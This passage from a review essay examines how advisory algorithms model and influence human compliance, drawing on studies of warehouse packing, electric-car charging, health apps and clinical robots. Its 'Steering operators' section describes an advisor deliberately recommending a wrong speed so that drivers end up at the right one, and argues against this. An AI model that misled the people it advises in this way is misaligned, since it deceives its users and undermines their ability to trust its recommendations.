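However, a selective advisor may encourage reliance in Meyer's narrow sense, because if advice appears only when an operator seems to be wrong, its absence suggests that the operator is right. Noti and Chen's model was right about whether to show advice in only 74% of cases, so silence was often misleading. Workers could revise an estimate only when advice appeared, so the experiment could not show whether silence made them overconfident. The method also requires the operator to answer first, which is impractical in a fire.

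### When compliance depends on the recommendation

People may follow some recommendations more readily than others, especially those close to what they would have done anyway. In *Managing Human Agents with Compliance-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, McLaughlin and Sinchaisri (2026) therefore let the chance of compliance depend on the recommendation, the person's habitual action and the history of advice.

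When people follow some recommendations more often than others, the second-best action can be the better one to recommend, even for a decision that doesn't affect later ones. For example, the best action might be worth 10 points but people follow that recommendation 30% of the time, while an easier action is worth 8 points and people follow that recommendation 70% of the time.

| Value of the habitual action | Average if the advisor recommends the best action | Average if it recommends the easier one |
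|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| 7 points | 7.9 | 7.7 |

If operators' usual action is poor, getting them to do something better matters more than getting them to do the best thing. An easier action offers little improvement when what they usually do is already good.

Some evidence suggests that this works in practice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a study of Alibaba's warehouses by Sun and colleagues, who changed the recommended box size for orders where workers were likely to overrule the software. Non-compliance fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

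An evaluator cannot treat compliance rates from before and after such a change as measures of the same thing. In the example above, switching to the easier action raises compliance from 30% to 70%, although the operators are no more willing than before to follow any given recommendation.

To estimate how compliance varies, McLaughlin and Sinchaisri need to know what operators do in each situation without advice. If withholding advice at random is unsafe, a designer could use records from periods when the system was down.

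The manuscript applies its ideas to experiments in which 490 people planned charging stops for an electric car. Some received precise advice, such as to charge by 45%, and others received a broad strategy, such as to charge enough for the next two stretches. The manuscript reports compliance of 82% with precise advice and 51% with broad advice. After the advice stopped, the rates were 52% for people who had received precise advice and 68% for those who had received broad advice.

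McLaughlin and Sinchaisri count any decision that loses at most 5 minutes compared with the best one, and some of their figures were measured after the advice had stopped, so these are not compliance rates in the usual sense. The results suggest that precise advice helps people more while they have it, but that they learn more from a strategy. Even this reading needs caution, because the manuscript reports an average loss of 223 minutes both before any advice and with precise advice, but elsewhere reports a median loss of only 18 minutes a round with precise advice.

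What people do when they refuse a recommendation also matters. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (Ma, Bastianello and colleagues, 2026) considers a driver who receives a recommended acceleration. Drivers might follow two recommendations equally often, but accelerate slightly too much when they refuse one and brake hard when they refuse the other. Its method learns from past records how often each response occurs, and picks the recommendation with the lowest expected cost. The researchers tested it on synthetic drivers whose responses did not change over time.

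### Compliance that changes with experience

In real use, operators' responses change. Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, model this for apps that give patients daily health recommendations. In their model, each patient has a level of engagement that partly carries over from day to day and determines the chance of compliance. Receiving a recommendation can lower engagement because it is a burden, while following one can raise it by forming a habit or lower it by tiring the patient.

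Suppose a patient starts with a 50% chance of following a recommendation. With one plausible set of values, that chance might rise to 55% the next day if the patient follows it and fall to 40% if not. An advisor that plans ahead might therefore start with easy requests or skip a day. In simulations with synthetic patients, planning ahead cut worst-case losses to between a third and a half of the next-best method's, though simpler methods were good enough for some types of patient.

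This model leaves out whether the advice turned out to be right, which is important for safety advice. Operators who follow a false alarm may become less willing to follow the next one, not more. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet doubt that anyone could solve a model of complex tasks in which trust and advice keep changing in response to each other. They suggest updating the estimate of *θ* from recent behaviour instead. An evaluator could do this by calculating *θ* over, say, the last 100 recommendations, though the estimate would be rougher.

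### Refusals that are right

In these models, refusals are mostly a problem to work around. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri state that the operator in their model has no relevant information that the advisor lacks. If a searcher skipped a recommended room because a colleague had just cleared it, the only effect would be a lower estimate of compliance.

Field evidence suggests that some refusals are well informed. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite an experiment in which merchants overrode 71% of a decision tool's recommendations. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.8% overall but raised profits for products whose sales were growing, where the tool had little past data.

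Using one *θ* for correct and wrong advice can therefore lead to a bad choice. The clinicians in Gombolay and colleagues' study accepted 90% of the robot's good recommendations but only 52% of all its recommendations, because they rejected much of its bad advice. If searchers behaved the same way, and the instruction to keep to the wall was correct, the short route would be worth about 8 points. A designer who used the overall rate would value it at 0.4 points and recommend the long route.

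Grand-Clément and Pauphilet conclude that trying to increase compliance is always beneficial, because the recommendations in their model are the best possible for the given compliance rate *θ*. If the advisor can be wrong, raising *θ* also raises over-compliance. Before trying to raise *θ*, a designer should check whether operators are mostly refusing correct advice or wrong advice.

### Steering operators

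An advisor that predicts how people will respond could use those predictions to manipulate them. If drivers usually go 10 km/h faster than a system recommends and the best speed is 60 km/h, the system could recommend 50 km/h. The drivers would reach the right speed, but only because the system had misled them. A driver who obeyed exactly would go too slowly, and one who noticed this might stop believing the system.

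Part of the answer is to optimize the advisor for good outcomes instead of compliance. An advisor optimized for compliance can score 100% by recommending whatever people were going to do anyway, which doesn't improve outcomes. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet say their objective is the combined performance of the person and algorithm, so compliance counts only if it improves the result.

This only partly answers the objection, since the system that recommends 50 km/h is also designed to produce a good outcome. The designer also decides which outcomes count, and operators may have other goals. Sun and colleagues suspected that some of Alibaba's workers chose larger boxes to save effort. A system that counts only packing costs would treat that choice as an error.

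Noti and Chen offer a more specific safeguard, which is to separate the algorithm that estimates risk from the one that decides whether to show the estimate. The risk algorithm is optimized only for accuracy, so it isn't rewarded for exaggerating a risk to influence the operator. The system can still steer the operator by withholding estimates, but the ones it shows are not adjusted to persuade.

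A designer who wants the advisor to recommend second-best actions can still be honest with operators, for example by labelling such an action as an easier alternative and showing the best action beside it. This may reduce compliance somewhat, but none of these studies measured by how much. The advisor should also log both the action it calculated to be best and the one it recommended, so that an evaluator can check how often they differ and whether operators were told.
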